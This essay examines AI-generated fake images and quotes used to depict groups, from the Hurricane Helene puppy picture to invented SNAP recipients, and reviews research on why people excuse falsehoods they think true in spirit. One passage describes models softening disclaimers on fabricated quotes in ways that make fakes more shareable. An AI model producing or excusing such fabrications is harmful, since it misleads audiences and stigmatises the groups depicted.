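# How AI systems should handle requests for invented images and quotes meant to show what a group is really like

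## What is being asked for, and how it differs from fiction, paraphrase and hoax

People use chatbots and image generators to make realistic pictures, video clips and quotations of things that never happened, to show what some group of people is like or what it is going through. The developer of an AI system has to decide in advance whether and how the system should help, because the same short request can come from a novelist, a teacher or someone about to post the result as news. One example is a picture of a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy, which spread on X in October 2024, in the days after Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States. Some of the posts drew millions of views.

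The girl pictured with a puppy after Hurricane Helene almost certainly did not exist. Travis (2024), in *FAKE Photo Shows Girl With Puppy After Hurricane Helene Flooding*, reported that an AI detector had found "substantial evidence" of an image generator, and that no news coverage of the rescues contained the photograph. PolitiFact compared several versions and found that the girl's shirt, the dog's markings and the boat differed between them. Huo (2024), in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*, recounted that Senator Mike Lee of Utah deleted his post of the image after X users attached a note saying it was probably AI-generated. Amy Kremer, who represented Georgia on the Republican National Committee, left her post up. "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter," she wrote, explaining that "it is emblematic of the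 trauma and pain people are living through".

404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* reports her as saying that she knew the image was fake, but she wrote that she did not know and that the answer would change nothing. What she took the picture to represent was also true, since the storm had killed 227 people by the count in Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy*. Others who left the picture up, however, used it to make different points. One conservative columnist captioned it as proof that the government had failed again, and another user tied it to a claim that the federal disaster agency had spent its money on migrants.

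A year later, in late October 2025, a US government shutdown threatened payments under SNAP, the federal food-aid programme that many Americans still call food stamps, and short videos spread in which invented recipients boasted of abusing it. *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP* (Duke, 2025) traced one of them to a TikTok channel. In it, a woman tells a reporter with a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone that she gets more than $2,500 a month in stamps and sells most of them for cash. That is about fourteen times the average benefit, which according to Futurism is $177 per recipient a month. The channel had labelled the clip as AI-generated, but copies on other platforms had no such label.

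The health-policy organisation KFF found in *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* that the clips mostly showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing, or bragging about living on benefits, and that several collected millions of views within days. But White people are the largest group among SNAP's roughly 42 million recipients, more than half of the recipient households with children have earnings, and over 98% of those receiving benefits were eligible for them.

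On 31 October Fox News Digital published an article headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". Its evidence was a set of these videos. It quoted one invented mother as saying "It is the taxpayer's responsibility to take care of my kids", and another on the seven fathers of her seven children. TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* reports that Fox then rewrote the article to be about AI videos going viral and added an editor's note at the bottom admitting the error. The rewrite kept the original URL and time stamp, which Techdirt's *Fox News Fell For AI-Generated Rage Bait* treats as concealment.

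Fox's writer believed the women were real. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* describes a social-media user who shared one of the clips, identified it as fake, and kept urging others to share it because it confirmed their view of food-stamp fraud.

### Two claims and four parties

Each of these items involves two claims. The *particular claim* is the stated or implied claim that a specific event happened, such as that this girl sat in this boat or that this woman told a reporter she sells her food stamps. The *general claim* is the point about a group or situation that the item is meant to illustrate, such as that flood victims are suffering or that people on food stamps are cheats. An *illustrative fabrication* is a realistic image, video or quote of something that did not happen or that nobody said, made to illustrate a general point. Its particular claim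 is false by definition. Its general claim may be true, false or too vague to test, and may change depending on who posts it, as the captions on the flood picture show. The *emblematic defence*, named after Kremer's word, is the argument that the false particular claim does not matter because the general claim is true.

Four parties are involved. The requester wants the item and knows roughly what it is for. The model produces it. The audience sees it, usually without the request. The group depicted has no part in the exchange but has to live with any effect on its reputation. Audience members who pass the item on become speakers themselves, and the emblematic defence often comes from them. Kremer, for example, was defending a picture whose origin she did not know.

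Two videos from the Philippines involve all four parties, on both sides of one dispute. In June 2025 the Senate had just sent back the impeachment case against Vice President Sara Duterte. AFP's *AI fakes duel over VP Duterte impeachment in Philippines* (2025) describes two AI-generated clips, one of schoolboys in a street interview who call the case politically motivated, and the other of an elderly fish seller who berates senators for protecting a thief. Duterte's brother, the mayor of Davao, said the schoolboys proved that "liberals" had lost the young. He was drawing a conclusion about millions of people from a few who did not exist. When the clip was revealed to be fake, Senator Ronald dela Rosa, who had shared it, answered, "Even if it's AI... I agree with the point."

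Fortune (2025) noted that neither clip impersonated anyone. A politician whose face appears in a deepfake can deny it and demand its removal, and some AI companies have promised to stop such fakes of real people. But no particular Filipino student could say that the schoolboy clip had falsely quoted him. Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University, told AFP that such invented street interviews were "a grey area" for that reason.

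### "Fake but accurate"

The emblematic defence predates generative AI, and its best-known slogan comes from newspaper headlines. On 8 September 2004, two months before a presidential election, a CBS *60 Minutes* programme presented four memos as coming from the files of Jerry Killian, the late officer who had commanded George W. Bush in the Texas Air National Guard. According to the memos, Bush had disobeyed an order to take a flight physical, and people higher up had protected him.

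The *Dallas Morning News* found Marian Carr Knox, then 86, the secretary who had done Killian's typing. Slover's *Ex-aide disavows Guard memos* quoted her as saying, "These are not real," and reported that the typeface matched neither of her typewriters and that some of the vocabulary belonged to the Army. But she also said, "The information in here was correct", and believed that someone had drawn on genuine memos. She said both things in the *Los Angeles Times*' *Ex-Guard Typist Recalls Memos Criticizing Bush* too. The Dallas headline described the papers as "fake but accurate in content". The *New York Times* headline was "Memos on Bush Are Fake but Accurate, Typist Says", as preserved in the history blog Today in History's *September 14, 2004 Fake but Accurate* (2017).

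A CBS spokeswoman stressed the second half, saying it was notable that Knox "confirms the content of the documents", which she said had been the story's main focus anyway. Six days later the network conceded that it could not prove the memos authentic and should not have used them. Their accuracy was also less certain than the headlines suggested. One memo described a colonel pressing for a kinder record of Bush's service eighteen months after the colonel had retired, and Knox agreed that he could not have had such influence by then. She could vouch for Killian's opinion of Bush, but much less for what the memos added to it. Unlike the food-stamp videos, this case concerned one named man, but in both cases defenders fell back on a broader claim when the particular one failed.

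### The landlord request and its neighbours

Suppose a user asks a chatbot: "Write a realistic quote showing what landlords really think of tenants." The model might invent this reply: "I don't have tenants, I have direct debits. If one complains, I find another." – Martin, 58, owns eleven flats. The reply makes a particular claim, that a man called Martin said this, and a general claim, that landlords despise tenants. Martin's age and his eleven flats make him seem like someone a reporter met, but they add no support to the general claim.

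The particular claim disappears when the same words appear in a novel. The reader never supposes that Martin exists, so she isn't deceived. The general claim can remain, since a novelist can still be unfair to landlords as a class, but the reader takes it as the novelist's view and doesn't mistake Martin for evidence. Satire depends on the same understanding, which its audience may not always have.

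A user might instead have a real source, such as a landlord she has interviewed, and paste in her notes and ask for the substance in a sentence. "One landlord told me he thinks of his tenants mainly as income" is an honest paraphrase, if that is what the notes contain. It reports a real person's view without presenting the wording as his, which quotation marks would do.

If her notes cover five landlords and she wants one speaker to voice what they had in common, the result is a *composite*, a single figure or quote assembled from several real ones. Martin still does not exist, although everything he says has a source. The anonymous maker of the schoolboy video made a similar claim, telling AFP that the boys' opinions came from real students. That may be true, but viewers had no way to learn how many students he had listened to or what the others thought.

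A marked reconstruction recreates what was said at a real event when the exact wording is lost, and is labelled as a reconstruction. For example, a tenant remembers a phone call in which her landlord refused to repair the boiler. She has no recording, so she asks for the call to be written as dialogue under the heading "reconstructed from the tenant's memory". The heading helps readers judge how far to trust the words. A *disclosure label*, a visible notice that AI made or altered an item, gives only the origin of the text or picture, not whether the call took place.

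A housing charity might want a model to play the same contemptuous landlord so that volunteers can practise difficult conversations. The model's lines could be identical to Martin's. But the volunteers know they are talking to software, and they need to believe only that a landlord might speak this way, as some presumably do.

Finally, the user could ask for the quote to be attributed to a real chief executive of a property company, so that his followers will think she said it. This is a plain hoax, which depends on the particular claim that she said it. Once it is exposed, the hoaxer has nothing left to defend, whereas someone who made an illustrative fabrication can still fall back on the general claim about the group. Until exposure, the audience cannot tell the two apart, and both leave it with the same kind of false belief.

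| Form | Particular claim the audience has to accept | General claim |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative fabrication | A real landlord said these words (false) | Landlords despise tenants |
| Novel's dialogue | None | At most the author's view of landlords |
| Honest paraphrase | A real landlord said something to this effect (true) | Only what the source supports |
| Composite | One landlord said all of this (false, though several said parts of it) | The view is common among those interviewed |
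| Marked reconstruction | A real conversation went roughly this way (as reliable as the memory behind it) | Usually none |
| Training persona | None | Some landlord might talk like this |
| Plain hoax | This landlord, often a named one, said these words (false) | Often none |

Martin's two sentences could appear unchanged in most of these rows. The rows differ in what the words are based on and what the audience understands about them, and most of that information is outside the text.

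### What the model can see

A chat model works from text: instructions from the company whose product it runs in, the user's message, and anything the user said or uploaded earlier. An image or video generator typically works from a written description, sometimes with a reference picture, and in some products a chat model writes that description for the user. Using these tools takes little effort. Bernard Senocip, who made the fish-seller video, told AFP that the eight-second clip took him about five minutes.

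Usually nothing in this material determines where the output will appear. Senocip put a "created by AI" tag on his TikTok upload but none on the Facebook version of the same clip. According to VERA Files' *Clip of students calling VP Sara impeachment ‘selective justice’ is AI-GENERATED* (2025), the schoolboy video was posted on 14 June with the hashtag #AI, a label from Meta and a watermark from Google's video generator Veo. Multiple Facebook accounts then reshared it as a street interview with students. The generator could not have had any information about that resharing when it made the file. An AI agent that posts the file itself has more information, because its task includes the destination, but it cannot track later copies.

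With the landlord request, the model cannot tell whether the user is drafting a sketch or laying out a leaflet unless the user says so, and some users will not have decided. It also cannot tell whether the user has any grounds for the general claim. It can ask the user, and it can look at the wording of the request. The user asks for something "realistic", which means a believable particular claim, and for "what landlords really think", which is a general claim, and mentions no story, interview or exercise.

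### How often the target is a community

Fakes about communities seem to be rarer than fakes of named politicians, though the evidence is thin. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) analysed 112 items that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had covered between January 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 58 (51.8%) misrepresented the actions or views of high-profile politicians, while 18 (16%) misrepresented the behaviour or treatment of particular communities, or attitudes to them. One AI-generated image purported to show a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital, an incident that never happened. It drew more than 1.7 million views after Elon Musk shared it.

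One in six is a rough figure. Most items fell under two to four topics, so the two counts can overlap. Full Fact chooses what to check by public interest and likely harm, so the sample isn't random, and it was definite about the use of AI in only 33 of the 112 cases. The 18 also include fakes mainly about somebody else, such as an image of police officers kneeling before a group of Muslims. Only two items featured text from a chatbot, so a quote like Martin's, pasted into a post, would hardly show up in this kind of data.

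The same study has a category close to the emblematic defence. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues class 18 items as "only narrowly inaccurate", meaning that the false element made no real difference to what people understood. Their example is an AI-generated image of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, in American custody in January 2026. The picture was fake, but US forces had detained him, and anyone acting on it would probably have acted the same way on a genuine photograph. Kremer could have said something similar about her flood victims. However, the Maduro judgement rests on a single event that reporters had already confirmed without the picture. Martin represents a claim about the attitudes of a very large number of landlords, and testing that would take a survey.

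## Why people accept a fake they think is true in spirit

Amy Kremer was indifferent to where the flood picture came from, and the user who promoted a food-stamp video called it fake. Most research on misinformation tries to explain why people believe it, but belief does not explain these reactions. Effron and Helgason (2022), in *The Moral Psychology of Misinformation*, describe this reaction as condoning, in which people recognise a claim as false but morally excuse it.

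Psychologists and sociologists offer three explanations. People may believe the broader message and see the false detail as a minor fault. They may apply a looser standard to their own side than to opponents. Or they may believe none of it and say they do to show loyalty. One person can fit all three, but each explanation suggests a different reaction when someone points out that an item is invented.

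### Literal detail and gist

Langdon, Helgason and colleagues (2024), in *'It's not literally true, but you get the gist'*, distinguish a statement's verbatim details, which are its specific, literal information, from its *gist*, the overall meaning a person takes from it. Each can be true or false. The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory, an account of memory in which people store a message's wording and meaning separately. In the invented landlord quote, the verbatim details are Martin, his age, his eleven flats and his two sentences about direct debits. Most readers would probably take the gist to be that landlords see tenants as income.

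A gist is similar to what the previous section called the general claim, except that the maker of the item chooses the general claim and each reader forms her own gist. Effron and Helgason's main example is the statement by Sean Spicer, Donald Trump's first press secretary, that Trump's 2017 inauguration drew the largest crowd in history. They take its gist to be that Trump was immensely popular. A supporter could know that the statement was false and still be sure of its gist.

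On this account, a person who condones a falsehood first recognises that its details are wrong. She then compares the gist with what she already knows, and her politics may bias the comparison. If the gist seems true, the falsehood seems less unethical, so she is less inclined to punish the speaker and more willing to like or share the statement. Effron and Helgason give the example of the false claim that guns kill 500 Americans a day, which is about four times the real figure. Someone who already thinks that guns kill far too many people may treat the wrong number as a detail.

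She may even feel that she is being honest. According to IEDP's *The Spreading of Nuanced Truth*, a summary of the same research, people tend to think it unethical to communicate a gist they consider false, but can find it acceptable to support a true gist with false evidence. General claims are also harder to disprove than specific ones, according to the summary. A reporter can find out whether a Fox station in Atlanta ever interviewed a woman about selling her food stamps, but to check whether people on food stamps are "cheats", the reporter would first have to decide what counts as cheating and how many of them would have to do it.

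In one survey that IEDP mentions, 21% of active Facebook users agreed that they had shared a political news story they thought at the time was made up. Others may have done so without admitting it. The figure doesn't show why people shared these stories, and some of the 21% may have done it to mock the story or to warn their friends.

### Imagining that it could be true

If belief in the gist matters, then anything that makes the gist seem truer should make a falsehood easier to excuse, even when nobody is fooled about the details. Effron tested this in studies published in 2018, having noticed that Trump's administration overstated the inauguration crowd and then suggested that more people might have come in better weather. He showed American participants false political claims of this kind and told them clearly that reputable, non-partisan fact-checkers had found the claims false. A random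 half then considered how each claim could have been true in different circumstances.

*It Might Become True* (Helgason and Effron, 2022) reports six experiments, with 3,607 participants in total, on how people judge a falsehood when they imagine that it might later become true. In one, described in Neuroscience News' *Lies That 'Might' Eventually Come True Seem Less Unethical*, 447 MBA students from 59 countries pictured a friend who had listed financial modelling on his CV without any experience of it. Some of them also considered that the friend could learn the skill in a summer course. Those students judged the lie less harshly, although the course would not have made the CV any more accurate when he sent it.

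In another of the six experiments, researchers showed 599 Americans six false political statements, some chosen to appeal to conservatives and others to liberals. One was that millions of people had voted illegally in the last presidential election. Another was that the average top chief executive earns 500 times as much as the average worker. Participants learned that the proven figure was 265 times, then completed a prediction that executives would soon earn 500 times as much "if …".

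In both lines of research, people could tell fact from fiction about as well after the exercise as before. But the exercise made falsehoods seem less unethical to people on both sides of American politics, especially when a falsehood suited their own views. In the 2022 experiments, it also made people more inclined to share falsehoods, but only those that matched their politics. Asking people to think carefully before judging did not remove the effect. Neuroscience News reports the direction of these differences but not their size.

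Helgason and Effron also measured how true the gist seemed. Participants who had imagined a future in which the statement came true rated its gist as truer, and the ratings were consistent with the idea that imagining made people more lenient by making the gist seem truer. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the researchers could randomly assign who did the imagining but not who believed the gist. Something else, such as general sympathy with the speaker, might have affected both ratings. The CV experiment shows that party politics isn't necessary for the effect, though it concerned a friend.

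Imagined alternatives are also useful to anyone who wants to excuse a falsehood. Effron et al. (2024), in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*, point out that imagining an alternative doesn't require observation, as collecting facts does. Nobody can check what would have happened in better weather. An event could also have happened in many other ways, so a person looking for a convenient alternative will usually find one.

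### A looser standard for one's own side

Under the gist explanation, people are fairly consistent and excuse whatever seems true to them in spirit. But they may also change their standard for judging a statement depending on who is speaking. Kim, Hahl and colleagues (2024), in *When Truth Trumps Facts*, tested this in six online surveys of American voters, most during Trump's first presidency and one in spring 2023. Participants read a divisive statement by a politician and a note that an outside fact-checking organisation had found it non-factual. They rated whether the statement rested on objective evidence or subjective impressions, and whether it was "true". They also said which mattered more for such a statement, objective evidence or sending "the right message about American priorities".

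One of the statements was a 2018 post in which Trump claimed that criminals and "unknown Middle Easterners" were mixed in with a caravan of migrants heading for the US border. Across five of the surveys, according to MIT Sloan's *Flexible morals* (2024), Trump's supporters rated statements like this an average of 3.65 out of 7 for being based on evidence, 0.9 points higher than other participants did. For truth, supporters gave an average of 5.2 and the others 2.2, a gap about three times as large. If the supporters had merely distrusted the fact-checkers, both of their ratings should have been high, but their average for evidence was a little below the middle of the scale.

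People meant different things by "true", and sometimes they were hardly making a factual claim. Ethan Poskanzer, one of Kim's co-authors, explains in University of Colorado Boulder's *Facts ignored* that people called the caravan post true in the sense that they wanted a stricter immigration policy. Counting the people in the caravan could not confirm or refute that wish. The same could happen with the landlord quote. A user who starts by claiming "landlords despise tenants" could, when asked for evidence, switch to "tenants need more protection". The second claim may well be right, but Martin's contempt is not evidence for it.

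Voters of both parties changed their standard to suit the speaker. The surveys included a highly misleading post by the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who wrote that police brutality was now a leading cause of death for young men "across the board" in the United States. Democrats favored judging the post by its message much more than Republicans did, averaging 2.13 against 3.53 on a seven-point scale where low numbers seem to stand for the message. If so, Republicans also leaned slightly towards the message, and the difference between the parties is safer to rely on than either average alone.

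A voter who supported Joe Biden gave a fuller defence of his false statement that people vaccinated against COVID-19 could not spread the disease. The voter said that most people know no vaccine can stop transmission completely, and that Biden was using strong, emotional language to encourage Americans to do the right thing in a crisis. This is close to the emblematic defence, but it also assumes that the audience would not take the words literally. The voter offered no evidence for that assumption, and a listener who took Biden literally might have visited an elderly relative too soon.

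It is hard to separate this double standard from belief in the gist. Kim says that people deny opponents the same leeway partly because they dislike the opponents' message, and someone who thinks a message is false sees no true gist that could excuse the factual error. A cleaner test would use a falsehood whose gist both sides accept. Effron and Helgason suggest that Democrats and Republicans could agree that guns kill many Americans, but Democrats might be more willing to say that this justifies the false figure of 500 a day. That difference could only come from the two sides applying different standards, but Effron and Helgason offer it as a possibility, not a finding.

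The surveys have other weaknesses. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Reveals Voter Moral Justifications for Politicians' Misstatements* that the researchers recruited people through the online platforms CloudResearch and Prolific, so the samples do not represent the national population. They used a new measure of moral flexibility that has no track record, and they tested only one kind of misinformation, divisive statements by partisan politicians. One survey also broke the pattern. In 2021 the team asked people who had voted for Trump in 2016 about his claim that the 2020 election was stolen. These voters were more likely to say that the claim rested on evidence than on impressions, so many of them apparently believed it was literally true.

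A British project avoids some of these problems. Joyner, Buchanan and Yetkili (2023), in *Moral leniency towards belief-consistent disinformation may help explain its spread*, ran two online studies about COVID-19 in the United Kingdom, where opinions on the virus did not follow party lines as they did in some other countries. They measured how much participants trusted the government's handling of the pandemic and how dangerous they thought the virus was. The false items praised or attacked the government, or played the danger up or down. Even after learning that an item was false, participants judged it more acceptable to spread when it matched their existing views. That leniency accounted for part of their greater willingness to share items they agreed with.

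Joyner and colleagues found the pattern even where party loyalty played no part and the beliefs were only a year or two old. This makes it more likely that the pattern would also appear with landlords. A tenant who has just lost a deposit has a new and strong belief about people like Martin that doesn't come from party loyalty.

### When the lie itself appeals

In the research so far, people forgive a falsehood. *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) examines a stranger case, in which a politician seems more authentic to his supporters because he lies openly. The paper distinguishes two kinds of lie. A special-access lie concerns facts the speaker is better placed to know than the audience, such as Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. The liar hopes nobody will find out and relies on everyone's expectation that people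 tell the truth. A common-knowledge lie concerns facts anyone can check. The speaker knows it is false and knows that his listeners know.

Someone who tells a common-knowledge lie breaks the rule of truth-telling openly. Listeners who trust the establishment will think less of him for it. But listeners who feel that the establishment has stopped representing them, a situation Hahl and colleagues call a crisis of legitimacy, may see the rule as one more thing the establishment imposes on them. A politician who breaks it loses standing with the establishment, and these listeners can take that loss as proof that he is on their side.

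The researchers tested the idea with an invented student election. Online participants ranked paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and were then told that their choices revealed their personality type, though the types were assigned at random. The election had one candidate of each type, and the issue was whether to ban alcohol on campus. The candidate who opposed the ban said that research linking alcohol to sexual assault had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In one version this was true. In the other, participants had already learned that it was false, and the candidate added that the research was by professors with a "radical feminist agenda".

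The researchers also varied whether participants of the candidate's type had a grievance. In the first study, the grievance was that the sitting student leader had ignored a student who needed help with financial aid. In the second, it was that the college administration favoured newcomers over established traditions. The table gives the candidate's average authenticity rating, from 1 to 7, among participants of his type.

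| Situation in the invented college | Candidate lied and insulted the researchers | Candidate did neither |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, grievance against the student leadership | 5.61 | 3.68 |
| Study 1, no grievance | 3.46 | 4.46 |
| Study 2, grievance against the administration | 5.22 | 4.71 |
| Study 2, no grievance | 3.68 | 4.72 |

Participants who shared the lying candidate's type and had a grievance rated him as more authentic than the honest candidate, by almost two points in the first study and half a point in the second. Those of his type without a grievance rated him about a point less authentic, so shared identity alone was not enough to win him credit. Participants of the other type never found him more authentic. Even his aggrieved supporters rated him as less considerate than the honest candidate in the first study (3.07 against 3.36). Hahl and colleagues found a similar overall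 pattern among people who had voted for Trump and people who had voted for Hillary Clinton, although those subgroups were small.

Each average in the table comes from 50 to 63 people. The candidate who lied always insulted the researchers as well, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the lie. The result also concerns a person whom supporters want to trust, and an anonymous quote from Martin has no such person behind it. Kremer did have followers, and when she left the picture up after critics had exposed it, some of them may have seen this as a refusal to let the critics set the rules.

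### Saying it to show loyalty

All the studies above take people's answers more or less at face value. Survey researchers have long suspected that some partisans support their side by giving answers they do not believe, which is called *expressive responding*. If this is common, a person who calls a fake "basically true" may only be showing support for their side.

Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said*, used Spicer's claim about the crowd to catch people doing this. Within days of the inauguration, they surveyed 1,388 American adults and showed them two unlabelled photographs, one of Trump's crowd in 2017 and one of Barack Obama's visibly larger crowd in 2009. They asked half of the participants which picture came from which inauguration. Among Trump voters, 41% answered wrongly, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of people who had not voted. Many of these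 could have been honest mistakes, since someone who had never seen the pictures and thought Trump was popular would naturally match him with the bigger crowd.

They asked the other half only which photograph had more people in it, which required no knowledge of politics. Yet 15% of Trump voters chose the one with fewer people, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters. If 2 or 3% of people answer wrongly out of carelessness, about one in eight Trump voters gave an answer they could see was false. The other 85% answered correctly, even though the dispute was all over the news and there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

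Schaffner and Luks had not registered their plan in advance, a step that stops researchers from choosing the most striking analysis afterwards. Ross and Levy (2023) therefore repeated the test in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, more than two years after the inauguration. They found the same effect, but it was smaller, as one would expect once the argument had become less heated.

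Outside this one test, the evidence for expressive responding is mixed. *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* (Garrett, Bond and Nisbet, 2025) describes a continuing debate over whether people who profess falsehoods are sincere. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study suggesting that Democrats and Republicans really did see the economy differently after the 2024 election. Loyalty probably explains a minority of answers, mainly on questions that have become a test of allegiance. It is usually more reasonable to assume that people who defend a fake mean what they say about its message.

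### From politicians' claims to AI images

Hardly anyone has tested these explanations on the output of image generators and chatbots. Recent studies of AI images mostly test whether people are fooled. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to show people an AI-generated picture or an invented quote about a group, tell them it is fake, and ask how wrong it would be to share it.

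American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* describes an experiment in which participants looked at a mixture of real photographs and AI-generated images. Later they saw the same pictures among new ones and judged whether each showed something real. They rated the familiar pictures as more credible, whether real or generated, and the effect was stronger among participants who were generally sceptical. PsyPost's *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook* describes research which found that users were less likely to look for signs of fakery when an image fitted their view of the world, such as an idealised scene of country life.

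Repetition also affects people who are not fooled. Effron and Medha Raj reported in 2020 that participants found a fake headline less unethical to publish or share if they had already seen it earlier in the session, even though it was clearly labelled and they correctly identified it as false. Effron and Helgason attribute the change to emotion. They argue that a fake makes people angry at first, but the anger fades each time they see it, and they then judge it less harshly. Unlike imagining, repetition had the same effect whether people agreed with a headline or opposed it, and the effect was weaker when people were asked to reason about their judgement. A food-stamp video that appears in a feed ten times could therefore seem more acceptable even to viewers who recognised it as fake on the first day. That prediction is based on studies of headlines, and a video of an angry woman might provoke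 anger that lasts longer.

An invented quote also differs from a politician's false statement in ways that could shift the results in either direction. It usually has no famous speaker, so there is less loyalty to protect, but it is also harder to correct. A fact-checker can replace 500 gun deaths a day with about 125, and the reader then knows how far off the claim was. There is no correct figure to put in place of Martin's quote. A reader who learns that he was invented is left with her earlier opinion of landlords and the memory of a vivid remark.

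### Telling the user "this is not real"

Suppose a chatbot writes the landlord quote and adds a note that Martin is invented. The user already knew this because he asked for the quote. The note corrects only the particular claim and doesn't address the general one, that landlords despise tenants. If he believes the general claim, the research on gist suggests that he will agree with the note and use the quote anyway.

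Models often soften the disclaimer on a fake quote. A model might write, "This quote is fictional, but it is the kind of thing a landlord could easily say" (an invented example). That wording encourages the user to imagine that the quote is genuine, which is almost exactly what Effron and Helgason asked their participants to do. If their results carry over, users would find the fake more acceptable to pass on than if the model had only told them that nobody said it. The effect should be largest among users who already dislike landlords.

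Asking people to think before sharing would probably do little, since careful thought did not remove the effect of imagining. Effron and Helgason think it is more promising to shift people's attention from the gist to the precise truth. A chatbot could do this by asking whether the user has spoken to any landlords and what they actually said. George Washington University's *Explaining the Gist of Why Misinformation Is False* (2024) supports a different approach. It describes a study in which people were more likely to share misinformation when it had a clear, simple message, and accurate information with an equally clear message could deter them. For the landlord quote, such a message might be that one made-up man cannot show what most landlords think. This addresses the general claim without requiring the chatbot to know whether the claim is true.

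If the user is applying a looser standard to his own side, a reversed example might show him that. The AI could ask how he would react if a landlords' association published a quote from an invented tenant who boasted of wrecking flats. Effron and Helgason think showing people their own double standard might help, but they expect partisanship to be the hardest influence to counter, because it probably works in several ways at once.

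A user who wants the quote so he can show which side he is on has even less reason to care that it is fake. If the pattern that Hahl and colleagues found for candidates also holds for posts, a warning from a large technology company might make posting the quote more appealing to people who feel that those in charge have abandoned them.

Being told "this is not real" should matter most to someone who thought Martin was a real landlord and has no firm opinion about landlords in general. But that person is usually a stranger who comes across the quote later, in a leaflet or a feed, and never sees what the chatbot told the user.

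## When one invented example can represent a group

Someone who reads Martin's quote in a leaflet cannot tell how many landlords share his view. If asked, the person who made the leaflet may say that the quote "captures what they really think". That can mean at least four things, some of which need far more evidence than others.

### Four readings of "what landlords really think"

On the *majority reading*, the quote captures what landlords think if more than half of them hold Martin's view. The *typical-member reading* requires that an ordinary landlord, someone near the middle of the range, holds it. The *comparative reading* requires only that the view is more common among landlords than among other people, and the *existence reading* requires only that some landlords hold it.

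Suppose a survey asks people whether tenants are "just a source of income", and 12% of landlords agree, compared with 4% of everyone else. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Reading | What has to be true | Result with 12% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half of landlords agree | Fails |
| Typical member | The landlord in the middle of the range agrees | Fails |
| Comparative | A larger share of landlords than of other people agree | Passes, since the view is three times as common |
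| Existence | Some landlords agree | Passes, and would pass at 1% |

"Typical" is the most ambiguous of these terms, because it can also mean the most common answer. If the survey offered nine attitudes to tenants, and 12% of landlords chose contempt while 11% chose each of the other eight, contempt would be the most common answer even though 88% of landlords chose a different one.

The comparative reading passes, but it supports less than it seems to. If landlords make up 5% of adults, a random thousand adults will include 50 landlords, of whom 6 see tenants as just a source of income, and 950 other people, of whom 38 do. So 38 of the 44 people who hold this view are not landlords.

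A genuine quote would show little more about landlords as a group than an invented one. A reporter who interviews twenty landlords at random has a 92% chance of meeting at least one who agrees with Martin. If she interviews twenty people who are not landlords, the chance is still 56%. Finding a real Martin would therefore prove only the existence reading.

The word "really" is also a problem because it suggests that landlords hide their opinion, so someone who believes the quote can dismiss the 12% as politeness. Sometimes he will be right, since people do conceal unpopular views from interviewers, but he needs other evidence to show it, such as anonymous surveys or records of how landlords treat their tenants. A quote made up by a model is not evidence of what landlords are hiding, because no landlord had any part in it.

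### Why "landlords despise tenants" hides the difference

People seldom attach a number to a general claim. They say "landlords despise tenants", which linguists call a *generic*, a sentence that generalises about a category without a word such as "some", "most" or "all". No fixed percentage makes a generic true. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* that "ducks lay eggs" sounds right and "ducks are female" sounds wrong, although more ducks are female than lay eggs. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" also sounds right, although fewer than 1% of them do. Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, give "Canadians are right-handed" as an example of a generic that sounds wrong, although about 80% of Canadians are right-handed.

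The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie offered an explanation in 2008, which Ralston outlines. In her theory, generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which doesn't depend on counting. The evidence a generic needs varies with the property. If the property is striking, and especially if it is dangerous, it is enough that some members have it and the others are disposed to have it. The sentence about mosquitoes meets this condition because an uninfected mosquito could pick up the virus and pass it on.

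Contempt from the person who controls your home is presumably a striking property too. On Leslie's account, then, "landlords despise tenants" could be true if some landlords despise their tenants and the rest are disposed to. The survey provides no evidence that the other 88% have that disposition.

In 2010, Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman tested how much evidence people require before they accept a generic, and how much they infer from one. They invented animals so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Some participants read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Others read that a given percentage of lorches, such as 30%, had purple feathers and judged whether the generic was true.

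People who read only the generic estimated, on average, that about 95% of the group had the trait. Those who saw percentages often called the same kind of sentence true at 30% or even 10%, and the levels they accepted averaged about 70%. That figure averages every level a participant accepted, so someone who answered "true" at 50%, 70% and 90% and "false" below that would score 70%. The gap between the two averages matters because it means a listener can take a generic to claim more than the speaker meant. Someone who knows that a minority of lorches have purple feathers can say "lorches have purple feathers" in good faith, and the listener will assume that nearly all of them do.

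The same thing happens with generic sentences about people. Cella and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 665 American participants. Some of the studies described invented peoples on an island the size of Alaska. The gap was as large for peoples as for animals, even though participants in a supplementary study had expected members of a human group to differ from one another more than animals of one kind do.

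The evidence for an effect of danger is weaker than Leslie's theory suggests. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) confirmed in three preregistered experiments that people accept generics about dangerous properties more readily, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effect.

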